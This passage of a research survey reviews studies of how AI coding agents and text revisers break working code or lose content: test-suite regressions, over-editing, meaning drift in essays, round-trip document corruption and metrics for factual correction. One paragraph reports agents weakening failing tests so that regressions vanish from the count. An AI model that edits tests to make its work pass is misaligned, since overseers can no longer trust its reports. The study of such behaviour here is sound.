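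The harm from writing tests first is just as concentrated. Four patches that broke every test account for 683 of the 799 failures. The unaided agent produced no patch for two of those four issues, so the results there can't be compared. On the Astropy issue with 322 tests, the agent told to write tests first broke only four tests, fewer than either of the other two agents.

The experiment therefore suggests that the map prevents rare disasters, but gives little reason to think it reduces ordinary breakage. Even the evidence on disasters is thin, because the counts were only three, five and one, each out of about 80 patches. A patch that fails every test has probably stopped the program from loading, so almost any test would have exposed it. The map may have helped mainly by prompting the agent to run a test at all. A second trial, with 25 issues and a different small model, can't settle this,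 because the agent broke no tests with or without the map.

Averages from other studies need the same scrutiny. Nashid and colleagues gave four agents 404 bugs, 372 in Java and 32 in Python, that each required changes in at least two separate places in the code. The agents received the original bug report, could run the full test suite, and had instructions to avoid regressions. The researchers compared the number of failing tests before and after each patch.

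| Agent and model | Bugs fixed | Average change in failing tests | Patches with more failing tests than before | Worst patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | −2.17 | 1.7% | +80 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | −2.16 | 2.5% | +47 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | +2.10 | 11.3% | +488 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | +1.50 | 10.4% | +543 |

Qwen Code left the number of failing tests unchanged in 58% of its patches. One patch accounts for more than 90% of the net increase, and without it the average would fall from between one and two additional failing tests per patch to about +0.1. Without its worst patch, Gemini CLI's average would drop from +2.10 to about +0.8.

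The measure also misses some regressions. A patch that repairs three tests and breaks three others scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. Seven of Claude Code's patches left more tests failing than before, but 29 left at least one test failing, so the number that broke something could be anywhere from 7 to 29. Nashid and colleagues also leave out patches that don't compile, even though these break everything that used to work. Gemini CLI had 25 of them.

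### When a better agent breaks more

The two stronger agents in that study fixed more bugs and did less damage, so regressions might fade as models improve. Yan and Kjolstad's results only partly support this. They gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, of which 194 asked for new features and five for refactoring. A language model wrote nearly all the task descriptions, and the researchers inspected them.

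Scorch suits the purpose because its tests are unusually thorough. Most generate random inputs in several storage formats and compare Scorch's results with those of PyTorch, an established library. Each agent also had to write tests for its new feature, and a patch passed only if every old and new test passed. The table splits each agent's 199 patches into those that passed, those that broke an old test, and those that failed without breaking an old test.

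| Model | Passed | Broke an old test | Failed without breaking an old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 (43%) | 54 (27%) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 129 (65%) | 32 (16%) | 38 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 (36%) | 56 (28%) | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 (39%) | 73 (37%) | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 117 (59%) | 47 (24%) | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 (32%) | 89 (45%) | 47 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 44 (22%) | 90 (45%) | 65 |

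The pass rate rose and breakage fell from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but both rose from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. The last column shows how both could rise. GPT-5.4 had 22 fewer patches that failed without breaking an old test and 17 more that broke one, so it passed five more overall. The pass rate alone would show a slight improvement, even though GPT-5.4 broke old behaviour about 30% more often.

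In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failures, all the tests it wrote for the new feature passed, but at least one old test broke. No other agent had as many failures of this kind. Some of those features may not have been fully correct, because an agent's own tests are weaker evidence than independent ones.

The task descriptions included an instruction not to run the test suite, which probably raised these breakage rates. Some agents ran tests anyway, including Claude Opus 4.7 in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. But for each agent, running tests had little relation to whether the patch passed. This fits Ceka and colleagues' finding that agents often pick unsuitable tests, since a test helps only if it covers the code that broke.

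### When agents break their own earlier work

In the studies so far, the agent makes one change and the researchers grade it. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has the agent keep working on its own earlier code. They turned stretches of the history of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. For each request, a language model wrote a specification based on the tests the developers had added at that point. After each request, a grader ran those tests and the tests for all the earlier requests. The agent saw neither the tests nor the results.

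The ten models tested include recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every required test passing. At least one passing test broke along the way in 23% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest share, and 43% by Kimi K3, the highest. Even a small risk per request could produce these figures. If every request carried the same independent risk, about 1.3% per request would produce the 23% over 20 requests, and about 2.8% would produce the 43%.

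Checking only a project's final state misses some of these failures. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 67% of chains with every test passing, but only 56% without a missed request or a broken test at any point. In the 11% that account for the difference, the agent repaired the damage by the end. Across the ten models, however, only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever passed again.

All but one of the models failed most often by breaking behaviour that the request didn't concern. Other causes included leaving out part of the specification and implementing the wrong logic. This ranking comes from a language model's labels for 4,787 failed requests, and a second model re-ran the 1,733 unclear cases. No human checked the labels, and Cuadron and Gupta treat them as indicative.

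The agents' code is not obviously more fragile than human code. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents completed the next request almost as often on their own code as on the developers', with an average gap of one percentage point and a maximum of four. A simpler explanation for why agents break their own work may be that consecutive requests come from consecutive changes in a project's history, so they often involve the same code. The next edit would then be most likely to break what the agent had just added.

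How often a model breaks working code also depends on the software it runs in. On 58 of the chains, GLM-5.3-Flash broke a passing test in 26% of attempts when it ran in the main experiment's simple command-line program. In three other agent programs with more tools, it did so in 36% to 62% of attempts.

One part of the study resembles the critique-and-revise loop. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Depending on the model, this raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, but it also raised the share of chains with a broken test by 3 to 9 points. The feedback was correct but didn't identify the fault, and every extra round of editing is another opportunity to break something.

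More specific messages made repairs more efficient. Naming the failing tests a single time worked about as well as three rounds of bare rejection. Repeating the bare rejection for eight rounds raised the share of failures that GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%. These figures cover only repairs, so they don't show whether a precise critique also causes less damage than a vague one.

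When the researchers rejected correct work at random, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra broke the code in only about 2% of the unnecessary repair rounds, far below most of the damage rates for the small models in the previous section. These agents had a specification, which those models lacked, and could run the code. The rejections also named no fault, so they gave the agents no plausible mistake to act on, unlike the critique that led Flash-Lite to change 17 circles to 7.

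### What a test suite can't settle

All these counts depend on test suites, which detect changes only in the behaviour they cover. Gaps in coverage affect the pass-to-pass set most, because nobody wrote those tests for this particular change. The function that returned `None` for a single score passed because of such a gap. Ceka and colleagues found that agents' patches often fitted the available tests too closely, and that having more fail-to-pass tests made it harder for a patch to pass without solving the problem.

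People who know a project can find damage that its tests miss. Alonso and colleagues cite a review organised by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in which maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest examined 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, with regressions and poor code quality among the main reasons. Because the patches had already passed the pass-to-pass tests, these regressions must be in behaviour those tests don't cover. Poor code quality is a separate complaint that includes working patches that change more than they need to.

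Tests can also reject correct code. When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed candidate tasks, and Ceka and colleagues report that the review removed 68.3% of them because of faulty tests, vague descriptions or problems with the software environment. Even after several rounds of automated checks, some hidden tests in BOBA-Bench depended on details of the developers' earlier code that the specification hadn't mentioned. Cuadron and Gupta noticed that a model would fail such a test when building on its own earlier code but pass it when building on the developers' code, and they removed 14 chains for this reason.

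An old test may also fail because the behaviour it checks is no longer wanted. In 255 of the 280 chains, the developers later replaced behaviour that an earlier request had introduced. By the twentieth request, this had made 24.5% of the tests for earlier requests obsolete, and the grader no longer required them to pass. Similarly, if a critique correctly objects to behaviour that an existing test requires, the right fix has to break that test, and a score that counts every newly failing test would penalise the fix. Someone therefore has to decide which tests still apply before counting the failures.

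The tests must also stay unchanged, because an agent can remove a regression from the count by editing the failing test. Yan and Kjolstad had two language models look for such edits, and in the cases they settled, they found weakened tests in no more than 2% of any agent's runs. Cuadron and Gupta avoided the problem by restoring their own copies of the test files before each grading run.

Asking another model to read the code is a poor substitute for running it. Cuadron and Gupta showed ten models unlabelled pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong. The models judged each implementation separately and were right 53% of the time overall. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A reviewer that strict would send a reviser to work on a lot of correct code.

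## Revisions that change more code than the fix needs

A patch can fix the bug and pass every test but also rewrite working code that nobody asked to change. Researchers call this over-editing. Reviewers have to read the whole change to find the repair, and behaviour that the tests don't cover may change without anyone noticing.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a short Python function with an off-by-one error. Changing one line fixes the error and passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests, none of which required the extra code. The researchers then gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch added between 2 and 60 lines, depending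 on the model, and newer models did not consistently make smaller patches than the ones they replaced.

### Measuring the excess

We can call an edit excessive only if we know how small it could have been, so Zhu and colleagues broke working code themselves. They took 400 functions from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and made one or two small changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept a function only if it then failed its tests. Undoing the changes gives a known minimal fix. About half of these fixes change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

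The distance *d* between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The measure of over-editing is then

excess = *d*(model's output, buggy code) − *d*(minimal fix, buggy code)

Suppose a buggy function has 50 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them. The fix's distance from the buggy code is 1/50, or 0.02. If a model returns an 80-token version that differs from the buggy code by 40 token edits, its distance is 40/80, or 0.50, and the excess is 0.48. A model that changed exactly as much as the minimal fix would have an excess of 0.

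A high excess distance doesn't prove that a repair contains unnecessary edits, because a bug may have more than one good fix. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess distance and found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, but could not decide on the other 4. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). If this single annotator's judgements are right, the measure is good enough for comparing models, but rejecting every patch above some threshold would discard a fair number of sound repairs.

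In another check, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing patches, each pair for the same bug, without seeing the scores. With ties excluded, the majority found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

The measure misses over-edits that break the function, because Zhu and colleagues average it only over repairs that pass the tests. They count those over-edits as failed repairs instead.

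### What the extra edits do

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five models. Each repair had an excess distance of at least 0.5 and could receive several labels.

| What the repair did beyond the fix | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks, validation or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the task afresh instead of patching the code | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs, side effects or which data the function modifies | 34.7% |
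| Added features such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% |

The third row matters most because a changed output can break whatever depends on it. One function recorded processor use and wrote each measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the function write all the measurements as a single list in JSON, a common data format. The tests passed, but another program that read the file line by line would probably fail. The averaging function that began to return a pair created the same kind of problem for code that used its result.

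The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 passing repairs. It found changed outputs or side effects in 1.6% of repairs that were no larger than the minimal fix, 17.9% of those with an excess of up to 0.1, and 36.4% of those with an excess of 0.5 or more. Even repairs that over-edited slightly were much more likely to change behaviour. These figures are rough, because five models that labelled a sample of the repairs agreed only moderately on this category, and a changed output isn't always wrong.

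Models made the largest excess edits (0.353 on average) on bugs in the boundaries of a slice, a section taken from a list. They still passed the tests on 87.4% of those bugs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain when models over-edit. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a wrong boundary looks like a symptom of a larger problem, such as missing input checks.

Training may encourage unnecessary changes, since a reward for passing tests doesn't penalise them. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct repairs produced more of them, but its edits also grew larger and larger. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) saw the same in a small model, whose average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during training.

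### Asking the reviser to preserve the code

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to change less code. Zhu and colleagues compared a plain request to fix the function with one that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They tested 50 settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The individual models in the table are the reasoning versions.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
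|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 0.232 | 78.2% | 0.171 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The extra clause reduced the average excess by a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Edits were smaller in all 50 settings, and more tasks passed in 40 of them. DeepSeek R1 was one of the 10 where the number of passed tasks did not rise.

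Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence of what the author wanted. The clause may also help by hinting that most of the code is right, which was true of every task in the experiment. When a critique calls for a larger change, the same clause might lead the model to change too little and leave the flaw in place. The pass rate doesn't measure how much of the gain came from avoiding new damage.

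Stricter wording reduced the edits further. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, asking for the smallest possible patch cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.035 and raised the pass rate from 79.0% to 80.8%. A limit of three edited lines cut the excess to 0.024, but the pass rate was only 79.3%.

Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on the excess. It raised GPT-5.4's excess from 0.327 to 0.395 with the plain request, but lowered it from 0.285 to 0.226 with the request to preserve the code. Larger models didn't reliably reduce the excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, bigger models generally passed more tests, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

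Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can pass many tests and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 does. In their full results, though, the models that over-edited most were among the weaker ones at repair. With the plain request, all 17 settings that passed at least 85% of the tasks had an excess below 0.15, while none of the seven with an excess above 0.3 passed more than 77%. Large edits may have caused some of those failures, or models that are worse at locating a bug may rewrite more code to improve the chance of fixing it.

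### Which edits were necessary

Edit distance measures how much a reviser changed, but not which changes helped. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) introduces two measures for this. It uses programs with up to four planted bugs each, so the researchers know the correct repair for every bug.

- Edit-level precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed.
- Bug-level recall is the share of planted bugs that the reviser fixed.

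To check whether the reviser fixed a particular bug, the researchers take the reference repair, replace its fix for that bug with the reviser's edit in the same place, and run the tests. Because the other bugs already have correct fixes, the result depends on that one edit. Suppose a program has three one-line bugs and a reviser edits ten lines, fixing two of the bugs with one necessary line each. Recall is 67% (two of three bugs fixed) and precision is 20% (two of ten edited lines necessary). The benchmark also gives some credit for a slightly longer fix if the reviser's approach needs the extra lines.

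On programs with single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with a precision of only 39.7%, despite instructions to make minimal edits. On a harder set with multi-line bugs, including some in real software projects, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about as many (85.1%) with a precision of 77.8%, so a high pass rate doesn't require broad rewriting. The gap between pass rate and precision remained in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 86.1% with a precision of 61.5% when Zhan and colleagues tested it on programs from the single-line set.

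When models had up to three attempts and could see the error messages from failed tests, they fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, which had access to the tests, had the highest precision in this setting, at about 50%.

The benchmark's most direct evidence of collateral regressions comes from a sample of failed repairs that the researchers inspected by hand, all of which contained some correct edits. In 39.2%, the largest group, the model fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error. In 31.4%, it left at least one bug unfixed but made no unnecessary edits, and in 29.4%, it left a bug unfixed and also made unnecessary or harmful edits. The sample excluded failures with no correct edits, so regressions must make up a smaller share of all failed repairs.

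### Whether smaller edits break less

Small edits can do a lot of damage. Zhu and colleagues created their bugs by making tiny changes to working functions, often to a single token. Limiting the size of an edit reduces how much code is at risk but doesn't make the remaining changes correct.

Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs of each buggy program from two small models and found that smaller edits passed the tests only slightly more often. The correlation between smaller edits and passing was 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for the other.

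The researchers also asked models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. Qwen3.6-27B left 31.1% unchanged and broke 15.5%. After training that penalised edited lines, its average edit on buggy programs shrank from 7.4 lines to 2.7. It then left 44.4% of the correct programs unchanged but broke 16.6%, so the share broken among those it changed rose from about 22% to 30%. But the same kind of training reduced breakage in two smaller models, slightly for one with 4 billion parameters and from 18.7% to 13.5% for one with 9 billion.

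*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in favour of local edits. Most language models write a program from beginning to end. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so it can erase and refill part of a program before finishing it. In the security version of the paper's method, Constrained Diffusion for Code (CDC), an analyser looks for vulnerabilities in the unfinished code. CDC then blanks out the tokens around each vulnerability, or adds blanks where code is missing, and gives the model a hint before it continues.

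Shao and colleagues compared CDC with re-prompting, in which a different model receives the analyser's report and rewrites the whole program. They used CWEval, a set of 108 programming tasks with tests for both function and security. The table shows the share of initially successful programs that each method broke.

| Program before correction | Broken by re-prompting | Broken by CDC |
|---|---|---|
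| Worked | 29.4% | 3.1% |
| Was secure | 23.1% | 0% |
| Worked and was secure | 21.7% | 0% |

The median correction involved 113 tokens with re-prompting and 12 with CDC, but the two methods also used different models. CDC used Dream-Coder, a diffusion model, while re-prompting used DeepSeek-Coder, which writes from beginning to end. The models started with different programs and succeeded at different rates. CDC also intervenes before the draft is finished, so a "regression" under CDC means that the model would have written a successful program without the intervention, not that it damaged a finished program it was asked to revise.

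The sample is also small. Without CDC, Dream-Coder produced a working and secure program for 12% of the tasks, or about 13 programs. Even if CDC broke 10% of such programs on average, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that it broke none of 13.

Results are more mixed on ordinary C++ problems, where CDC aims for working code instead of security. The published counts imply that on HumanEval-X, CDC broke about 5% of the programs that already worked (3 of 62) and re-prompting broke about 17% (17 of 98). On MBPP-C++, re-prompting broke a slightly smaller share than CDC, about 2.5% (6 of 238) compared with about 3.5% (4 of 114), even though re-prompting's median correction was nearly three times as large.

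Other comparisons favour rewriting, but they too change more than the size of the edit. In tests by Wang-Lin and colleagues, search-and-replace edits broke more correct programs than whole-file rewrites did. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) covers programs that control robots. In its experiment, editing a failed program changed less code than writing a new one but recovered only 21.4% of the failures, a lower rate than the alternatives. The editing condition changed both the code the model saw and the instruction it received, so the experiment can't show which lowered the recovery rate. It also didn't measure damage to programs that already worked.

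## Lost content and altered meaning in revised text

Prose has no equivalent of a program's test suite, which specifies the behaviour a revision has to keep. Writers rarely list the facts, qualifications and examples that a paragraph must still contain after an edit, and no error appears when one is lost. The leaflet in the first section became easier to read but lost its warning about alcohol, and someone who saw only the new version would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

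Sentences depend on each other, much as functions in a program do. A conclusion may rest on a figure from three paragraphs earlier, and "this risk" stops making sense once someone deletes the sentence that named the risk. To find such damage, a reader has to compare both versions and know what the author meant. This is slow, so most researchers use a measurement instead. The common measurements miss different kinds of damage.

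### Essays revised by their authors and by models

Authors know best what a text was supposed to say, so their own revisions are a useful comparison for those made by models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after a human expert commented on its wording and content. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise.

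The researchers gave the models five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it. They tested each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

The researchers used embeddings to measure changes in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and texts with similar content should land close together. The researchers reduced these points to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which the essays varied most, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer, nearly parallel, and ended in a region that contained no student's essay.

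A simpler measure, based on word frequencies, gave a similar result. It is 0 when two texts have the same word frequencies and rises as those frequencies diverge. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their own drafts. Claude changed the essays least of the three models, but its general revisions still averaged 0.476.

In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, even though this no longer follows, and removed the "perhaps".

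Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before rejecting them, including lost profit in other parts of the economy. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the student's position but replaced all four objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The new paragraph is shorter and smoother, and a reader couldn't tell from it that any objections were missing. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

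### Grammar corrections and "minimal" edits

The paper claims that meaning shifts even when the instruction asks for minimal edits or grammar corrections, but its prompts make this less certain.

The "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". It limits the length of the essay but otherwise invites a complete rewrite, and the models seem to have read it that way. With the expert's comments, their "minimal" edits averaged between 0.570 and 0.616 on the word-frequency measure, more than Claude's general revisions. They also moved the essays about as far in embedding space as instructions to expand them:

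| Model | Shift after "minimal" edit | Shift after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.225 | 0.199 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.294 | 0.383 |

The models in these tests were never asked to keep their edits small, so the results don't show that models ignore such a request. When Zhu and colleagues explicitly asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, edits shrank in all 50 settings.

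In the main comparison, the models asked to correct grammar also received the expert's comments, many of them about claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that changed the content may have been following the critique. GPT-5 mini's grammar corrections moved the essays by 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them, and Gemini's by 0.012 and 0.033. (These figures come from a different embedding model from those in the table, so the two sets aren't comparable.) For general revisions, the models changed the essays less when they had the comments.

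The comparison of general revisions is the most reliable part of the study because students and models worked from the same draft and the same critique. The models changed far more, but their revisions aren't necessarily worse for that, since a student short of time may have done less than the critique called for. The students never judged whether the models' versions preserved their intended meaning.

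Authors may also accept a text that has drifted from what they would have written. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who had a model write much of their essay found the result less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. Participants chose how much to use the model, so other differences between the groups may explain some of this.

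### What an embedding distance measures

An embedding combines topic, wording and style in one point. If a reviser turns a personal essay into impersonal prose, the point can move a long way without any claim changing. The models did make the essays more impersonal. Under the "minimal" instruction, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. By contrast, Claude's reversed comparison stays on the same topic and uses much the same ideas, so it may barely move the point.

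The parallel arrows are good evidence that models push different essays towards a similar way of writing. They can't show how many of those essays' arguments changed. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out differences along any other dimension.

### Edits that a second edit should undo

Measuring lost content would be easier if the correct result of each edit were known in advance. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, achieved this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One of their tasks uses the accounts of a non-profit organisation:

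1. The model receives the accounts as one file and an instruction to split them into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one, in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original file.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark tests models on round trips, each made up of an edit and a second edit that reverses it. A perfect model would return the original content, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and computer code. Most of the documents are a few pages long. Each run consists of ten round trips, or 20 edits, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need.

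These edits follow ordinary instructions, not critiques, and the documents have no flaw that the model is asked to fix. The benchmark therefore measures only how much of a document the model preserves as it keeps editing.

The comparison depends on the type of document. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. The score drops if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg. The table shows average scores for six of the 19 models, where 100 means that all the content was preserved.

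| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 together lost about half. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after one round trip but almost 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial may not show which model will do less damage over a long job.

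Most of the loss came in sudden drops, though the averages make it look gradual. For every model, round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such drop. Someone who checked only one or two edits would often have found nothing wrong.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. A simple completeness check, such as counting the ingredients in a recipe, would catch a deletion but not a wrong quantity, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

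Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, were harder than local changes.

Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on it, a level that even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to do best in fields where a program can check the answer during training. The result is consistent with the regressions that coding agents caused in larger projects, because rearranging a short file and putting it back is a different task from adding a feature to a library full of code that depends on it.

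### Why tools did not help

A model that rewrites a whole document can make a mistake anywhere in it. With a search-and-replace command or a short program, it could change one passage and leave the rest untouched. Laban and colleagues tested this by letting four GPT models read files, write files and run code. Final scores fell for all four, including from 71.5 to 68.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 49.5 to 40.4 for GPT-4.1.

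The models often didn't use the tools in a way that would protect the text. GPT-4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code alone and mostly wrote out the files itself, while GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45%. With the tools, the models also had to read two to five times as much text, which may have hurt their accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee careful edits, but it is much weaker evidence about how well targeted edits work when a model makes them.

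*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 follow-up from Microsoft Research, describes the benchmark as a stress test whose simple set-up doesn't represent commercial systems. It says those systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised software. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of such systems.

The round-trip method can't distinguish damage caused by the edit from damage caused by its inverse. A half-finished edit may also score well because it was easy to undo. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six. The method works only for reversible edits, so it can't test a request to make a paragraph clearer or more persuasive.

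The 25% loss probably overstates the damage that the best current models would do on the same test. All the tested models now have newer successors or rivals, and scores had been rising fast, from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4.

### Correcting facts by deleting them

In factual correction, the target flaw is a claim that is false or lacks support. The easiest way to remove it is to delete the claim, and a reviser unsure which claims are false can delete every doubtful one. A common score, factual precision, rewards this because it counts only the claims that remain:

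precision = supported claims / all claims in the text

Suppose a short biography makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 12 of them, so its precision is 60%. A cautious reviser deletes 15 claims, including seven of the supported ones. The remaining five are all supported, so precision rises to 100%, even though the biography has lost more than half of its correct information.

Adding a measure of recall changes the result. A score called F1@K sets a number *K* of supported claims that a good answer should contain. If a text has *S* supported claims, its recall is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, and F1@K combines this with precision as

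2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* = 12, the original biography has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.75. The shortened version has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/12, or about 0.42, so its score falls to 0.59.

The recall term discourages wholesale deletion, but it still can't identify a regression because it counts how many supported claims a text contains, not which ones. A reviser that replaced the subject's date of birth and profession with two correct facts about her home town would keep the same score. To detect that loss, the score has to compare the revision with the original.

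### Scoring support and preservation together

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed a score that does this. Their system checks and corrects text written by a language model. It generates questions about the text and searches the web for answers. For each answer, one step decides whether the evidence disagrees with the text, and if it does, another step edits the text. The disagreement serves as the critique and the editing step as the reviser.

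The score has two parts. Attribution, *A*, is the share of sentences in the revised text that the evidence fully supports, according to human judges. Preservation, *P*, measures how much of the original survives. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

2*AP*/(*A* + *P*)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values. A revision with *A* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with *A* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.9 scores 0.72. A reviser could reach perfect attribution by replacing the text with a web page, since the page supports itself. That revision would have *P* = 0 and a combined score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

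Preservation is itself a product of two measures. Judges first decide whether the revision fully preserves the intent of the original, which gives 1 or 0. The result is then multiplied by a measure of how much of the text stayed the same, character by character:

1 − (character edits / characters in the original)

This is the same kind of edit distance as in the previous section, but counts characters instead of tokens. If there are more edits than characters, the value is 0.

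One of the test passages names the chairman of a pay commission in India and states that the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. According to the evidence, it reported in 2015. RARR changed only the year of the report. EFEC, an older editor trained on single sentences, kept only the statement that the commission was created in 2014. That statement is fully supported, so EFEC scored 100% for attribution, but the judges gave it 0% for preservation.

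The next table shows average results, in percent, on three kinds of text. LaMDA is a dialogue model that looks up evidence and revises replies. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the combined score the same texts would have received without edits, using their original attribution and a preservation of 100%.

| Text | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined score | Score with no edits |
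|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 52.3 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
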